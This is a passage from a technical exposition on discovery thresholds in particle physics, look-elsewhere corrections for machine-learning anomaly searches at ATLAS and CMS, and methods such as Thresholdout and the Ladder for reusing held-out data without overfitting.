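The first change would make it harder to claim the discovery of a new particle. Trial factors of several hundred are common within a single analysis, so a local five sigma can be as little as three or four sigma globally. Under this change, ATLAS could still have announced the Higgs boson in 2012, but CMS would have had to wait.

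One objection is that this allows for the look-elsewhere effect twice. Grosso and colleagues answer that the correction covers only the published analysis, and that the five-sigma margin is still needed for all the other searches. This answer is reasonable for a search over many masses. It is also fair to a single pre-specified measurement, whose local and global significance are the same. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* gives the example of the neutrino mass ordering, where physicists ask which of two possible arrangements of the masses is correct. They have no range to scan, so no correction is needed.

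The 3.5-sigma threshold is a weaker requirement for processes that almost everyone expects to exist. Suppose 90% of such predicted processes are real and tests have 80% power. About 0.003% of the confirmations claimed at 3.5 sigma would then be due to chance. If only one in 1,000 proposed new particles is real, about 0.04% of discoveries claimed at five sigma would be due to chance. Claims at the weaker threshold would therefore be more reliable, as long as the prior expectation is sound.

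A recent result falls between the old threshold and the proposed one of 3.5 sigma. In November 2026 the LHCb collaboration published *Evidence for the decay B⁰→μ⁺μ⁻ and improved measurements of the decay Bₛ⁰→μ⁺μ⁻* (2026). The Standard Model predicts that about one B⁰ meson in ten billion decays into two muons, and the collaboration expected only 26 such decays in its main sample. Highfield (2026) reports in *How Science Works* that the analysts, who worked blind, had given themselves about a 30% chance of success. When they unblinded the data, they found 3.0 sigma, and one of the leaders, Harry Cliff, worried that it might be 2.999. According to EconoTimes' *CERN's LHCb Finds Evidence of Neutral B⁰ Decay* (2026), adding earlier data raised the significance to 3.2 sigma, but CERN still requires five to confirm the decay.

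The history of this decay supports some caution. An earlier joint analysis by LHCb and CMS also reported evidence for it, which later analyses did not confirm. The decay can still be real even if the first apparent signal was partly a fluctuation.

Pairs of Higgs bosons are the main example in the proposal. The Standard Model predicts them, but physicists have not yet observed them. *Combination of ATLAS and CMS searches for Higgs boson pair production* (2026) reports an observed significance of 1.1 sigma, compared with the 1.3 sigma expected on average if the Standard Model is right. If significance grows as the square root of the data and the methods stay the same, reaching an expected 3.5 sigma would take about seven times as much data, and reaching five sigma would take about 15 times as much.

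A lower threshold makes it easier for a lucky fluctuation to trigger an early announcement. In *Improved analysis of non-resonant Higgs boson pair production* (2026), ATLAS reports a significance of 2.6 sigma in one decay channel where it expected 1.2. The estimated rate is 2.6 times the prediction, although the two are compatible within the uncertainties. If physicists announce a process as soon as it crosses 3.5 sigma, their first estimate of its rate will tend to be too high. Lyons notes that a rate clearly above or below the prediction would itself be a discovery, so such a claim should face the stricter threshold.

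Passing a threshold also doesn't establish that the predicted process caused the excess. In an example from Lyons, physicists expect 1 event from background alone and 10 from background plus signal. They observe 10, which is 5.2 sigma above the background and exactly what the signal hypothesis predicts. They then collect ten times as much data, so the two hypotheses now predict 10 and 100 events, and they observe 31. That is 5.3 sigma above the background, but it is so far below 100 that the data are about 100 million times more likely under the background-only hypothesis. Physicists would notice this immediately if the paper gave both the observed and the expected significance.

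Lyons had suggested a finer scale in 2013, with separate thresholds for 14 kinds of search, based on how surprising the result would be, how much it would matter, how many places physicists had searched and how large the systematic uncertainties were. He set three sigma for single top quarks, five for the Higgs boson, seven for pentaquarks and more than eight for neutrinos faster than light. Under these thresholds, physicists would have rejected the false pentaquark claims at 5.2 and 6.2 sigma and OPERA's claim of faster-than-light neutrinos, but accepted the real pentaquark at 12 sigma. But Lyons suggested only four sigma for the muon's magnetism, and the discrepancy between measurement and prediction passed that threshold before theorists revised the prediction. Crivellin has since dropped it from a list of anomalies that might point to new particles.

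A scale this fine leaves physicists arguing about which row a new claim belongs in. The 2026 proposal is easier to apply because it has only three categories. Lyons has also suggested publishing p-values without any threshold, or asking a panel of respected physicists, such as the directors of large laboratories, to decide whether a result counts as a discovery.

### Screening and confirmation

The third category covers searches for any departure from the Standard Model. The global p-value below which physicists pursue an excess has ranged from 0.1% at the Tevatron to 5% at ATLAS. Grosso and colleagues propose a global threshold of three sigma, or 0.135%. They argue that the choice of exact value carries little risk, because flagging an anomaly is not a claim of discovery.

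After flagging an anomaly, physicists would publish it, formulate a specific signal hypothesis and test that on new data.

Under the two-stage rule, a chance anomaly would have to reach three sigma globally and then five sigma in a new dataset. If the second stage is a single test, the probability of passing both is 0.00135 × 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 2.6 billion. This is equivalent to a global threshold of slightly over six sigma, so the rule is stricter than requiring five sigma globally in one search. With a trial factor of 10,000, it also takes about 20% more data, because an anomaly must reach about 5.1 sigma locally to pass the first stage and then five sigma in the new dataset.

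The two-photon excess at 750 GeV reached only 2.1 sigma globally, so this rule would not have flagged it. It would have flagged the Tevatron's largest mass bump, which was 4.1 sigma after correction, although the probable cause was poor modelling of jets. Grosso and colleagues therefore want screening methods to locate an anomaly within the data and estimate how much of it systematic uncertainties could explain. Otherwise physicists would mostly be following up faults in the simulation. New data from the same detector may not reveal such a fault, as with CDF's bump near 145 GeV, so an independent experiment is a better check.

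### The cost of additional tests

If physicists run N times as many tests and want the same chance of a false discovery, they have to divide the p-value threshold by N. The table starts from five sigma. Its last column shows how much data a signal needs to reach the new threshold on average, assuming that significance grows as the square root of the amount of data.

| Increase in the number of tests | Threshold | Data needed |
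|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 sigma | 1 |
| 10 times | 5.4 sigma | 1.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 6.2 sigma | 1.5 times |
| 1 million times | 7.2 sigma | 2.1 times |
| 1 billion times | 8.1 sigma | 2.6 times |

The amount of data needed rises slowly with the number of tests. Running k times as many tests adds only about 2 ln k to the square of the required significance, and the data needed is proportional to that square. Each thousandfold increase in the number of tests therefore requires additional data equal to about half the original dataset. If AI agents ran a million times as many tests as physicists do now, roughly doubling the data would compensate, provided that chance was the only source of error.

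*Binary Hypothesis Testing* reports that trial factors of up to 1,000 reduce a local significance of 5.9 sigma by a factor of only about 1.2. At three sigma, a trial factor of 250 reduces the significance by a factor of three or more. Searching widely is therefore much less of a problem for a field with a strict threshold.

Testing the same data repeatedly as they accumulate also has a small effect. Physicists who check for a signal after every new batch get more chances to catch a fluctuation at its peak, which Grosso and colleagues call the "look-elsewhen" effect. The largest significance that chance produces this way grows only as √(2 ln ln n), where n is the amount of data. As n increases from a million to a trillion, that expression rises from 2.3 to 2.6. Where a correction is necessary, physicists can use the method from clinical trials, in which researchers plan a few interim analyses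 beforehand and set a stricter threshold for each.

Doubling the data can compensate for many additional tests, but it is still expensive at a collider. LHCb recorded twice as much data in 2024 and 2025 as in all its earlier runs, but only after a major upgrade to the detector. An experiment that has finished running can't collect more. With a fixed dataset, a signal with an expected significance of six sigma passes a five-sigma threshold 84% of the time, a 6.2-sigma threshold 42% of the time and a 7.2-sigma threshold 12% of the time. Raising the threshold for everyone would therefore cause experiments to miss real discoveries, including experiments that measure one quantity and have no additional tests to correct for.

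### Systematic errors and selective analysis

The calculation changes completely if systematic errors dominate, because an experiment may then never reach a higher threshold, however much data it collects.

Cowan (2026) describes a method called "errors on errors", which treats the size of each systematic uncertainty as itself uncertain. In the simplest case, this replaces the normal curve with Student's t distribution, which has much heavier tails. If systematic error dominates a measurement and physicists know its size only to within about 20%, a nominal five-sigma result has a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, equivalent to 3.6 sigma. A nominal 7.2-sigma result is equivalent to 4.4 sigma. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7.2 sigma would make false alarms a million times rarer under the normal curve, but here it makes them only about 28 times rarer. This calculation still assumes that physicists have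 thought of every source of error, which the OPERA collaboration had not.

Lyons argues that physicists should allow for uncertain systematic errors in the analyses that have them, rather than raise the threshold for all experiments. Grosso and colleagues leave open whether results dominated by systematic uncertainty, or obtained without blinding, should face an additional penalty.

The threshold needed to guard against selective analysis is harder to judge. An analyst who makes 20 yes-or-no choices can produce about a million versions of the analysis, and a threshold of 7.2 sigma would be strict enough even if they reported only the most significant one. With 100 such choices, the threshold would have to be about 12.7 sigma. An analyst who can decide which individual events to keep, or stop looking for errors once a result seems right, has far more options than that, and nobody can count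 them afterwards. Blinding removes most of this freedom and requires no additional data.

### Thresholds in other fields

Other fields have had similar arguments about much looser thresholds. In *Redefine statistical significance* (2018), Daniel Benjamin and more than 70 colleagues proposed lowering the usual threshold for new discoveries from p < 0.05 to p < 0.005 and calling results between the two "suggestive". For a two-sided test, this raises the requirement from 1.96 to 2.81 sigma. If one tested hypothesis in 11 is true, at least a third of the significant results at 0.05 are false, even with perfect power. At 0.005, the minimum false share is about 5%.

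Keeping the power at 80% under the new threshold takes about 70% more participants, which is a large increase for making false alarms ten times rarer. At the same power, moving from 5 to 6.2 sigma takes about 45% more data and makes false alarms 1,000 times rarer.

Benjamin's group also cited a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. About half the original results with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with about a quarter of those between 0.005 and 0.05. This supports treating the weaker results with more suspicion, but about half of the stronger ones also failed to replicate. The stricter threshold would not have solved psychology's main problems, which included small samples and selective reporting.

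Daniël Lakens and more than 80 colleagues replied in *Justify your alpha* (2018) that no single threshold suits every study. They worried that larger samples would leave less money for replication, and proposed that researchers choose and justify a threshold before collecting data. Grosso and colleagues recount that Ronald Fisher presented the 5% level as a convenience, while Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson treated the choice of threshold as a trade-off between false alarms and missed effects. The weakness of Lakens and colleagues' proposal is that researchers could justify whatever threshold makes their study easiest to run. The three categories proposed for particle physics are a compromise, because the threshold would vary with the type of claim but physicists would agree on it in advance.

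Finance is closer to particle physics, because many researchers search the same records for patterns. In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016), Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu listed 316 factors that researchers had proposed to explain why some shares earn more than others. They argued that a new factor should have a t-ratio above 3 instead of the usual 2. A t-ratio is an estimate divided by its standard error, so in large samples it is nearly the same as a two-sided sigma. Three is a lenient minimum, because a Bonferroni correction for 316 tests at 0.05 would require about 3.8, and the list leaves out factors that researchers tried and never published.

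Harvey, Liu and Zhu also thought that a factor derived from economic theory should face a lower threshold than one found by searching the data, much as Grosso and colleagues do for processes the Standard Model predicts. But economic theories are flexible enough to explain many patterns after the fact, so this concession is easier to abuse in finance. Finance researchers also can't run the experiment for longer. For an effect of a given size, raising the t-ratio from 2 to 3 takes 2.25 times as much data, so a test that needed 50 years of share prices would need more than 110.

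## When a machine-learning model chooses where to look

The corrections described so far start from something a physicist can write down, such as a list of tests or a range of masses. A machine-learning model that learns from the observed data what an anomaly looks like provides neither. It can respond to a chance cluster of events in any combination of variables. The look-elsewhere effect still applies, but nobody can count the places where the model could have found an anomaly, because the physicist sees only the region it selects.

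### Fixed models and models that learn from the data

Most machine learning in particle searches avoids this problem. Physicists simulate a specified signal and the background, train a classifier to tell them apart, and freeze it before applying it to real data. Even a poor classifier can't have adapted to fluctuations in data it wasn't trained on, so physicists need to correct only for what they scan afterwards, usually the mass.

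An anomaly search has no specified signal to simulate, so the model must learn from the observed data. If physicists calculate the p-value from the same data, they repeat the mistake in Freedman's regression, with far more freedom to select. Grosso and colleagues place searches on a continuum, from a test for a single, fully specified signal to a test whose alternative hypothesis is any shape the model can represent. A bump hunt is close to the first end because only the position of the bump is free.

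The number of places such a model searches depends on its resolution, the finest structure it can detect. If each event has four measured properties, a model that distinguishes ten levels of each property has 10,000 cells in which to find an excess, while one that distinguishes three levels has 81.

In some models, the user sets the resolution. Kernel methods, for example, build their fit from smooth bumps of a chosen width. A neural network's resolution depends on its architecture and training, and nobody can determine it just by inspecting them. Physicists also can't match the resolution to the signal, because they don't know what the signal looks like. Two teams that train different networks on the same data can therefore have very different trial factors, with no formula for calculating either.

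### Weakly supervised bump hunting

The most common compromise keeps the bump hunt and uses a model to choose which events go into it. In CWoLa ("classification without labels"), physicists look for a heavy particle that decays into two jets. They assume the particle would produce a narrow bump in the jets' combined mass, and that its jets would differ in some unknown way from ordinary ones.

1. Choose a window of masses, and use the ranges on either side as sidebands.
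2. Train a classifier to distinguish events in the window from events in the sidebands, using properties of the jets that are unrelated to the combined mass.
3. Keep only the events that the classifier rates most typical of the window, such as the top 1%.
4. Fit a smooth background to the masses of the remaining events and test for a bump in the window.
5. Move the window and repeat.

No event carries a label saying whether it is signal, but the classifier can still learn the difference. CMS's *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025) gives the reason. If a fraction f of the events in the window are signal, the ratio of the density of the data to the density of the background, for events with properties x, is

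R(x) = (1 − f) + f × p(x | signal) / p(x | background)

R rises with the ratio of signal to background, so ranking events by R gives the same order as the best possible signal classifier. If 1% of events are signal, R is about 2 where signal events are 100 times as concentrated as background events. *Anomaly Detection for Physics Analysis and Less than Supervised Learning* (2020) reports a simulated search in which this procedure raised an excess from 1.5 sigma to 7 sigma.

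If there is no particle, f is zero and R equals 1 everywhere. Training still produces a classifier, but it ranks events by chance differences between the window and the sidebands. If it is then applied to the events it was trained on, it keeps events from regions where the window has too many by chance and discards those from regions where it has too few, which creates a bump from noise. Moving the window adds a second, ordinary look-elsewhere effect.

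CWoLa can also produce a false bump through systematic error rather than chance. Jets from heavier pairs tend to have more momentum, so a classifier given the momentum can learn to pick out events whose mass is in the window. Keeping the events it scores highest then creates a bump even in pure background. Testing the classifier on new data would not remove this error, because the new data have the same relationship between momentum and mass. CMS reduces it by reweighting the jets in training so that their momenta have the same distribution in the window as in the sidebands. A variant called CATHODE learns how the background changes with mass in the sidebands, generates artificial background events for the window, and trains the classifier to distinguish the real events there from the artificial ones.

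### A learned likelihood ratio

In CWoLa the model selects events, and an ordinary fit supplies the p-value. In the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM), which Raffaele Tito D'Agnolo and Andrea Wulzer proposed in 2018, the trained model is itself the test. Physicists compare the observed data with a reference sample that represents the null hypothesis. They multiply the expected density of events by e^f(x), where f is a neural network or a sum of kernels, and train f to fit the data as well as possible. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between this fit and the null hypothesis:

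t = 2 × [sum of f(x) over the data − w × sum of (e^f(x) − 1) over the reference sample]

Here w scales the reference sample to the number of events expected. Raising f where there are observed events increases the first sum, while the second sum penalizes predicting more events there. If f is zero everywhere, t is zero.

The formula has the same structure as q(m) in a bump hunt, but a flexible function f replaces the bump of fixed shape. Training adjusts f to maximize t, which sets the location, shape and size of the anomaly in one step. Even pure background gives a positive t, because some f always fits the noise better than f = 0 does. To interpret t, physicists therefore need to know how large it gets without a signal. The p-value they then calculate is already global for the variables that went into the model.

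### Rerunning the whole search

The most direct way to find out is to use pseudo-experiments, as for a fixed list of tests, but physicists have to train a new model from scratch on each simulated dataset, with the same settings, before doing the rest of the analysis. Each simulated search can then pick out random fluctuations as freely as the real one. The method uses all the data for both training and testing, and Grosso and colleagues call it the gold standard where it is feasible. As before, the result is only as accurate as the simulated background.

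The drawback is computing time. Confirming five sigma takes about ten million pseudo-experiments, as in a bump hunt, but each one also requires new training. At one minute per training, this would take 19 years on a single machine. Real searches need much more time. CMS's version of CWoLa trains separate networks for 12 mass windows, two jets, five held-out portions of the data, four choices of validation data and three random starting points, or 1,440 networks for a single dataset. Checking a three-sigma threshold for flagging anomalies takes far less computing time, since 10,000 pseudo-experiments would produce 13 or 14 results above it.

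The Gross-Vitells shortcut doesn't help, because it requires q(m) to follow a known distribution at each mass. A network's test statistic generally follows no standard distribution, and the network may have thousands of adjustable weights and no single quantity like the mass along which to count upcrossings. Physicists therefore have to simulate the tail. NPLM's developers have limited the network's weights until simulated values of t matched a standard curve. Such a match would allow extrapolation, but simulations can confirm it only as far into the tail as they reach.

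A permutation test avoids simulating new data. If the model compares two samples that have the same distribution under the null hypothesis, physicists can pool the events, shuffle their sample labels, and retrain the model. Repeating this gives the distribution of the test statistic without any model of the background. The test requires one training per shuffle and is valid only if the two samples are interchangeable. A simulated reference sample with small inaccuracies breaks that condition, and so do CWoLa's sidebands if the jet properties change with mass. Where neither simulation nor permutation is possible, physicists can resample the observed data or, preferably, draw random samples from a background curve fitted to them, but the result is approximate.

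Regularisation, which means restricting what a model can learn, reduces the problem. Physicists can limit the size of a network's weights so that the fitted function stays smooth, build the fit from a few kernels, or stop the training early. The model can then fit fewer fluctuations, so a real signal needs a smaller test statistic to stand out. However, the model can no longer detect signals finer than its resolution. Physicists also still have to calibrate the result, because regularisation doesn't produce a correct p-value by itself.

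### Splitting the data

Physicists can avoid most of the retraining by training on one part of the data and testing on another. The model may still overfit its training data badly, but the fluctuations it has learned are absent from the test data. In *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025) measured how much splitting the data reduces a search's sensitivity.

They began with an example that needs no machine learning. They drew 25,000 random points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, divided the plane into 25 squares, and picked the square with the largest excess relative to expectation. P-values calculated from the same points were far too small, because the calculation ignored the search over 25 squares. Testing the chosen square on new points gave correct p-values. Neural networks and decision trees showed the same pattern, both on these points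 and on simulated LHC collisions.

The third method they tried was k-fold splitting. Physicists divide the data into k parts, often five. For each part, they train a model on the other parts and use it to select events in that part. They then add up the selected events from all k parts and calculate one p-value.

| Method | Share used to train each model | Share tested | p-values without a signal | Sensitivity of the classifier |
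|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data for both | 100% | 100% | Far too small | Highest |
| Half and half | 50% | 50% | Correct | Lowest |
| Five-fold | 80% | 100% | Sometimes too small | In between |

Testing on half the data reduces the expected significance by a factor of √2, so a five-sigma signal becomes a 3.5-sigma one even if the classifier is as good as one trained on all the data. It is usually worse, because it was trained on fewer signal events.

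The five-fold method remains biased, even though no model scores an event it was trained on, because it adds the parts together as if they were independent. Each part alone gives a valid test. But suppose chance has produced a large excess in one region of the full dataset. Some of it probably lies in every part, so all five models learn to select that region, and all five parts then contain too many events there. The total is the same as if one model had picked the region using all the data. A small excess is more likely to disappear when physicists split the data, so the bias is worst for the very small p-values on which a discovery claim depends. The bias also grew as Hein and colleagues increased the number of parts from two to five to ten, because the training sets overlap more.

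Stopping the training early removed the five-fold bias for neural networks in the two-dimensional example. It did not remove the bias for decision trees, probably because a tree scores each group of events directly from the training data, however early the training stops. Early stopping also made the networks less sensitive than any other choice did. A network sometimes began to recognise the signal only after about 40 passes through the data, and by then early stopping had usually returned it to its state after one of the first ten.

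Hein and colleagues therefore recommend accepting a small bias and correcting for it. They ran the search on signal-free datasets, plotted how often each calculated p-value occurred, and fitted a curve to convert calculated p-values into these observed frequencies. This worked for the five-fold method. When they trained and tested on the same data, some calculated p-values were exactly zero, and they could not fit a curve for decision trees or for networks without early stopping.

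Five-fold splitting with a fitted correction is a reasonable way to find leads, but it is a weak basis for a discovery claim because nobody has shown that the correction holds at five sigma. Data not used in training are safer for such a claim, provided that physicists don't revise the model after seeing the result.

### Running several models

Physicists rarely know which model would suit an unknown signal, so they often run several and look at the most significant result. This adds another selection step, and the Bonferroni correction is too strict for it because models run on the same data usually give correlated results.

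Pseudo-experiments account for the overlap if physicists run every model on each simulated dataset. They must convert each result to a p-value before comparing the models, using that model's results on simulated data without a signal, because a test statistic of 50 may be common for one model and rare for another.

Grosso and colleagues describe versions of this for kernel methods, in which each kernel width counts as a separate model. Wider kernels detect broader anomalies. Running several widths together is nearly as sensitive as using the best one, which doesn't have to be known in advance. The additional correction is small because neighbouring widths give similar results. A permutation method called MMDAgg does the same for two-sample tests by shuffling the labels once for all widths.

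If physicists also scan over mass, they must correct for both kinds of selection together. In one NPLM search design, they first calibrate each kernel width with pseudo-experiments, then apply the Gross-Vitells method to the mass scan. This method can therefore still help with the part of a search that has an explicit range.

### Anomaly searches at the LHC

The LHC Olympics 2020, a challenge organised by Gregor Kasieczka, Benjamin Nachman and David Shih, was an early public test of these methods. Participants received three simulated datasets, called black boxes, without knowing what was in them. One contained no new particle, but several teams reported finding one in it. The challenge's practice dataset, which has a known signal at 3.5 TeV, became a common benchmark, and Hein and colleagues based their collision tests on it.

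ATLAS published the first weakly supervised search of real LHC data in the same year, using only the masses of the two jets. ATLAS's *Search for new phenomena in two-body invariant mass distributions* (2023) later used an unsupervised method, an autoencoder. This is a network that compresses the description of an event and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained mostly on ordinary events reconstructs unusual ones badly, so the size of the error serves as an anomaly score.

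ATLAS trained the autoencoder on a random 1% of its 166 million selected events, describing each with 1,287 quantities. It then looked for bumps in nine mass spectra, using three increasingly strict cuts on the anomaly score. The largest excess was 2.9 sigma locally, near 4.8 TeV in the combined mass of a muon and a jet, and it appeared only with the loosest cut.

Training on the data probably did little harm in this search. The autoencoder learned what a typical event looks like, not how one mass window differs from its neighbours, and ATLAS left the nine masses out of the autoencoder's inputs. The ordinary look-elsewhere effect was the bigger concern, because ATLAS searched nine spectra and, as Chekanov and Weik note, gave no significance covering all of them. In the earlier ATLAS search for pairs of jets, chance would have produced an excess of 2.8 sigma or more in about 30% of spectra.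 If the same held here, the probability of an excess of 2.9 sigma or more somewhere in nine independent spectra would be roughly 90%.

*Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (2025) describes ATLAS's second weakly supervised search. The search used seven overlapping mass windows, three sets of jet properties, two methods of estimating the background and two cuts, for a total of 84 results. ATLAS split the data into five parts so that no classifier scored the data it was trained on, and combined ten classifiers with different random starting points so that no single unlucky training run would decide the outcome.

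Before examining the results, ATLAS ran the search on three kinds of test data that should contain little or no signal. It dropped an eighth window, at the lowest masses, because that window failed this check. ATLAS also measured the average significance the method produced on ten test datasets and subtracted it from the real results, which lowered them by up to 0.5 sigma. Ten datasets are enough to find a shift in the average but too few to measure how often the method would produce a false three-sigma excess.

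The largest excess was 1.26 sigma. The largest of 84 independent results would typically be about 2.4 sigma, while 1.26 sigma is typical for the largest of six or seven. This fits with the heavy overlap among the 84 results, although the subtraction also lowered them. The lowest window that passed had a deficit of almost three sigma with the looser cut. A deficit can't be a sign of a new particle in this search, but one that large could mean that the background estimate was slightly too high.

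CMS ran five methods on the same collisions, one of them in two versions. *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure* (2024) describes the search, and *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) lists the largest excess from each.

| Method | How the model learns | Largest local excess | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATHODE-b | Window against artificial background, with information on bottom quarks | 2.9 sigma | 2.3 TeV |
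| QUAK | Simulated examples of several signals | 2.6 sigma | 4.7 TeV |
| VAE-QR | Autoencoder | 2.3 sigma | 4.9 TeV |
| CATHODE | Window against artificial background | 2.2 sigma | 2.3 TeV |
| CWoLa and Tag N' Train | Window against sidebands | Below 1.5 sigma | |

The agreement between the two versions of CATHODE at 2.3 TeV adds little evidence, because they use the same events and nearly the same variables. CMS tested 43 masses between 1.8 and 6 TeV. With six models, that makes at most 258 tests. Multiplying the p-value for 2.9 sigma by 258 gives 0.48. The tests overlap, so the true global p-value should be lower, but nothing in the table suggests a new particle.

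CMS took several steps to guard against selection bias. For each network in its CWoLa method, it trained three copies from different starting points and kept the one that selected the most events in the mass window. This choice favours upward fluctuations, but CMS made it using validation data separate from the data that supplied the final events. CMS also checked that the methods found no false excesses in a simulated dataset without a signal or in a control region. These checks would reveal a large bias, but not the small bias in the tail that Hein and colleagues found with five-fold splitting.

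To test whether these searches could find a new particle in real data, CMS treated the top quark as if it were unknown. The classifier isolated it at more than ten sigma before any correction. The jets it selected had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a bottom quark and had three prongs, which together identify the top quark. In simulations of two possible signals, all the anomaly methods were more sensitive than a plain bump hunt, though less sensitive than a search designed for the signal. For a particle whose jets each have six prongs, the best method could reach five sigma with a signal 6.4 times smaller than the plain bump hunt needed.

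CMS now also uses anomaly detection to decide which collisions to record. According to Vami, two algorithms selected more than four billion events in 2024, including some that the usual criteria would have discarded. A model that runs during data-taking is fixed before each collision, so it can't adapt to fluctuations in the events it selects. Physicists plan to search this dataset next, and any model they train on it will need the same calibration as the others.

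## Reusing one held-out dataset to choose and test models

Held-out data allow one fair test, but people usually score a model, change it and score it again on the same data, often hundreds of times. Each score reveals a little about the chance features of the held-out examples. A model built using many scores can therefore fit those features even though it was never trained on the examples. Researchers call this adaptive data analysis because each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

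### Accuracy from pure noise

Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples with random labels, 0 or 1, which the analyst can't see. No classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on new examples. The analyst does the following:

1. Submit 500 classifiers that guess at random, and get a score for each.
2. Reverse every classifier that scored below 50%, so that it predicts 0 instead of 1 and 1 instead of 0.
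3. Take a majority vote of all 500 and submit the result.

The majority vote scores about 57% on the reused test set and 50% on new data.

A random classifier's accuracy on n random labels has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point here. After the reversals, every classifier's accuracy is at least 50%. A normally distributed quantity is on average √(2/π), or 0.80, standard deviations from its mean, so the classifiers' average accuracy is now about 50.4%.

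On any one example, the correct votes therefore outnumber the wrong ones by an average of 500 × (0.504 − 0.496), or 4 votes. This lead has a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4 votes. The majority is right when the lead is positive, which has probability Φ(4/22.4) = Φ(0.18) = 57%, where Φ(z) is the area under the normal curve to the left of z. For k classifiers and n examples,

accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn))) ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

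The second approximation holds when k is much smaller than n.

In an ordinary significance test, a score of 57% is 14 standard deviations above 50%. A Bonferroni correction for 501 tests makes almost no difference, because it assumes that the analyst fixed all 501 in advance. The final classifier is one of 2^500 that the analyst could have built, one for each pattern of reversals. After a correction for that many tests, about 10^150, the 57% score would not be significant. If the analyst had reported only the best of the 500 random classifiers, its score would have been about 51.5%, and the Bonferroni correction would have worked.

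*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar attack on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. This version discards the low-scoring classifiers instead of reversing them. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but the attack works as long as scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. For 10,000 labels, that is one percentage point.

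### How many questions a dataset can answer

Theorists call each request a query. A query asks how often something is true in the whole population, such as how often a classifier is right, and an answer is valid if it is close to the population value. If the analyst fixes k queries before seeing any data, the probability that at least one sample average is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × e^(−2ε²n)

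With 10,000 examples and an allowed error of three percentage points, this probability stays below 5% for up to 1.6 million queries. If the analyst can use earlier answers, about 90 random classifiers and a majority vote are enough to produce an error of three points.

Adding random noise to the answers allows the same data to be used for more queries. The table shows roughly how many queries can be answered to a fixed accuracy with n examples.

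| Choice of queries | Method of answering | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Sample averages | Exponential in n |
| Dependent on earlier answers | Sample averages | Proportional to n |
| Dependent on earlier answers | Sample averages with noise | About n² |
| Dependent on earlier answers | Unlimited computing time | Exponential in n, if each example has few enough properties |

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient algorithm with a sample of n examples can guarantee valid answers to more than about n³ adaptive queries. The proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It uses a hypothetical analyst who knows the population but not which examples are in the sample. The analyst sends about n² queries based on a fingerprinting code, a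 technique for tracing pirated copies of digital content. If the answers are accurate, they reveal one of the examples. The analyst excludes that example and repeats the process, and after about n rounds knows nearly the whole sample. The analyst can then easily write a query that the algorithm gets wrong. In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman lowered the limit to about n², which algorithms can reach by adding noise to their answers.

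These proofs assume an adversary who already knows the truth and wants to break the system. They show that no efficient method can protect every possible analyst, but not that ordinary researchers will get wrong results. They also require the number of properties per example to be large relative to the sample size. Hardt and Ullman give genome studies as a real case, with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome.

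### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst consult held-out data repeatedly. The analyst has full access to a training set but can use the holdout set only through Thresholdout, which has a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B.

1. Add random noise to T.
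2. Receive a query, and calculate its average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. Compare the difference between the two averages with the noisy threshold, after adding fresh noise for this query.
4. If the difference is below the threshold, return the training average.
5. If it is above, return the holdout average with noise added, reduce B by one, and draw new noise for the threshold.
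6. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

When the training average is accurate, the analyst learns only that it is close to the holdout average. The algorithm reveals a holdout value only when the analyst has overfitted the training set, and the noise hides the contribution of any single example. Hiding individual contributions this way is a form of differential privacy, which was developed to protect personal records. It works here because an analyst who can't detect the effect of any single example also can't fit a model to the examples' chance features.

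The number of holdout examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, but it grows much faster with the budget B. With the theorem's constants and a budget of ten, keeping 500 answers accurate to within five percentage points with 95% probability takes about 65 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say that these constants are not meant for direct use, and they chose looser settings for their own experiment.

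That experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. The simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction, by at least one standard deviation, in both sets. The analyst then combined the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout set, the reported accuracy was over 63%. This is higher than the 57% in the random-classifier example because dropping the weakest variables raised the average chance correlation from 0.8 to 1.5 standard deviations.

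With T set to 0.04, Thresholdout reported an accuracy close to the true 50%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. They note that k-fold cross-validation would not have prevented the false result, because the analyst would still have chosen the variables and tested the final classifier on the same data.

### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard is an easier case, because it only has to report the best score so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the algorithm repeats the old score, so the competitor doesn't learn how far the submission fell short.

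With a margin of one percentage point, the best score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. This limits how many different histories the leaderboard could show, and therefore how many classifiers a competitor could build in response. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) after k submissions. The error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow as √(k/n).

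The Ladder would reveal very little in the random-classifier example, because only about seven scores in a random sequence of 500 set a new record, and fewer do so by a clear margin. Blum and Hardt also wrote a version that sets the margin automatically, requiring an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the top ten hardly changed. That competition had already shown little overfitting, so this test shows that the Ladder does little harm to a sound leaderboard. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the theorem and from simulated attacks, in which its scores stayed close to the true ones.

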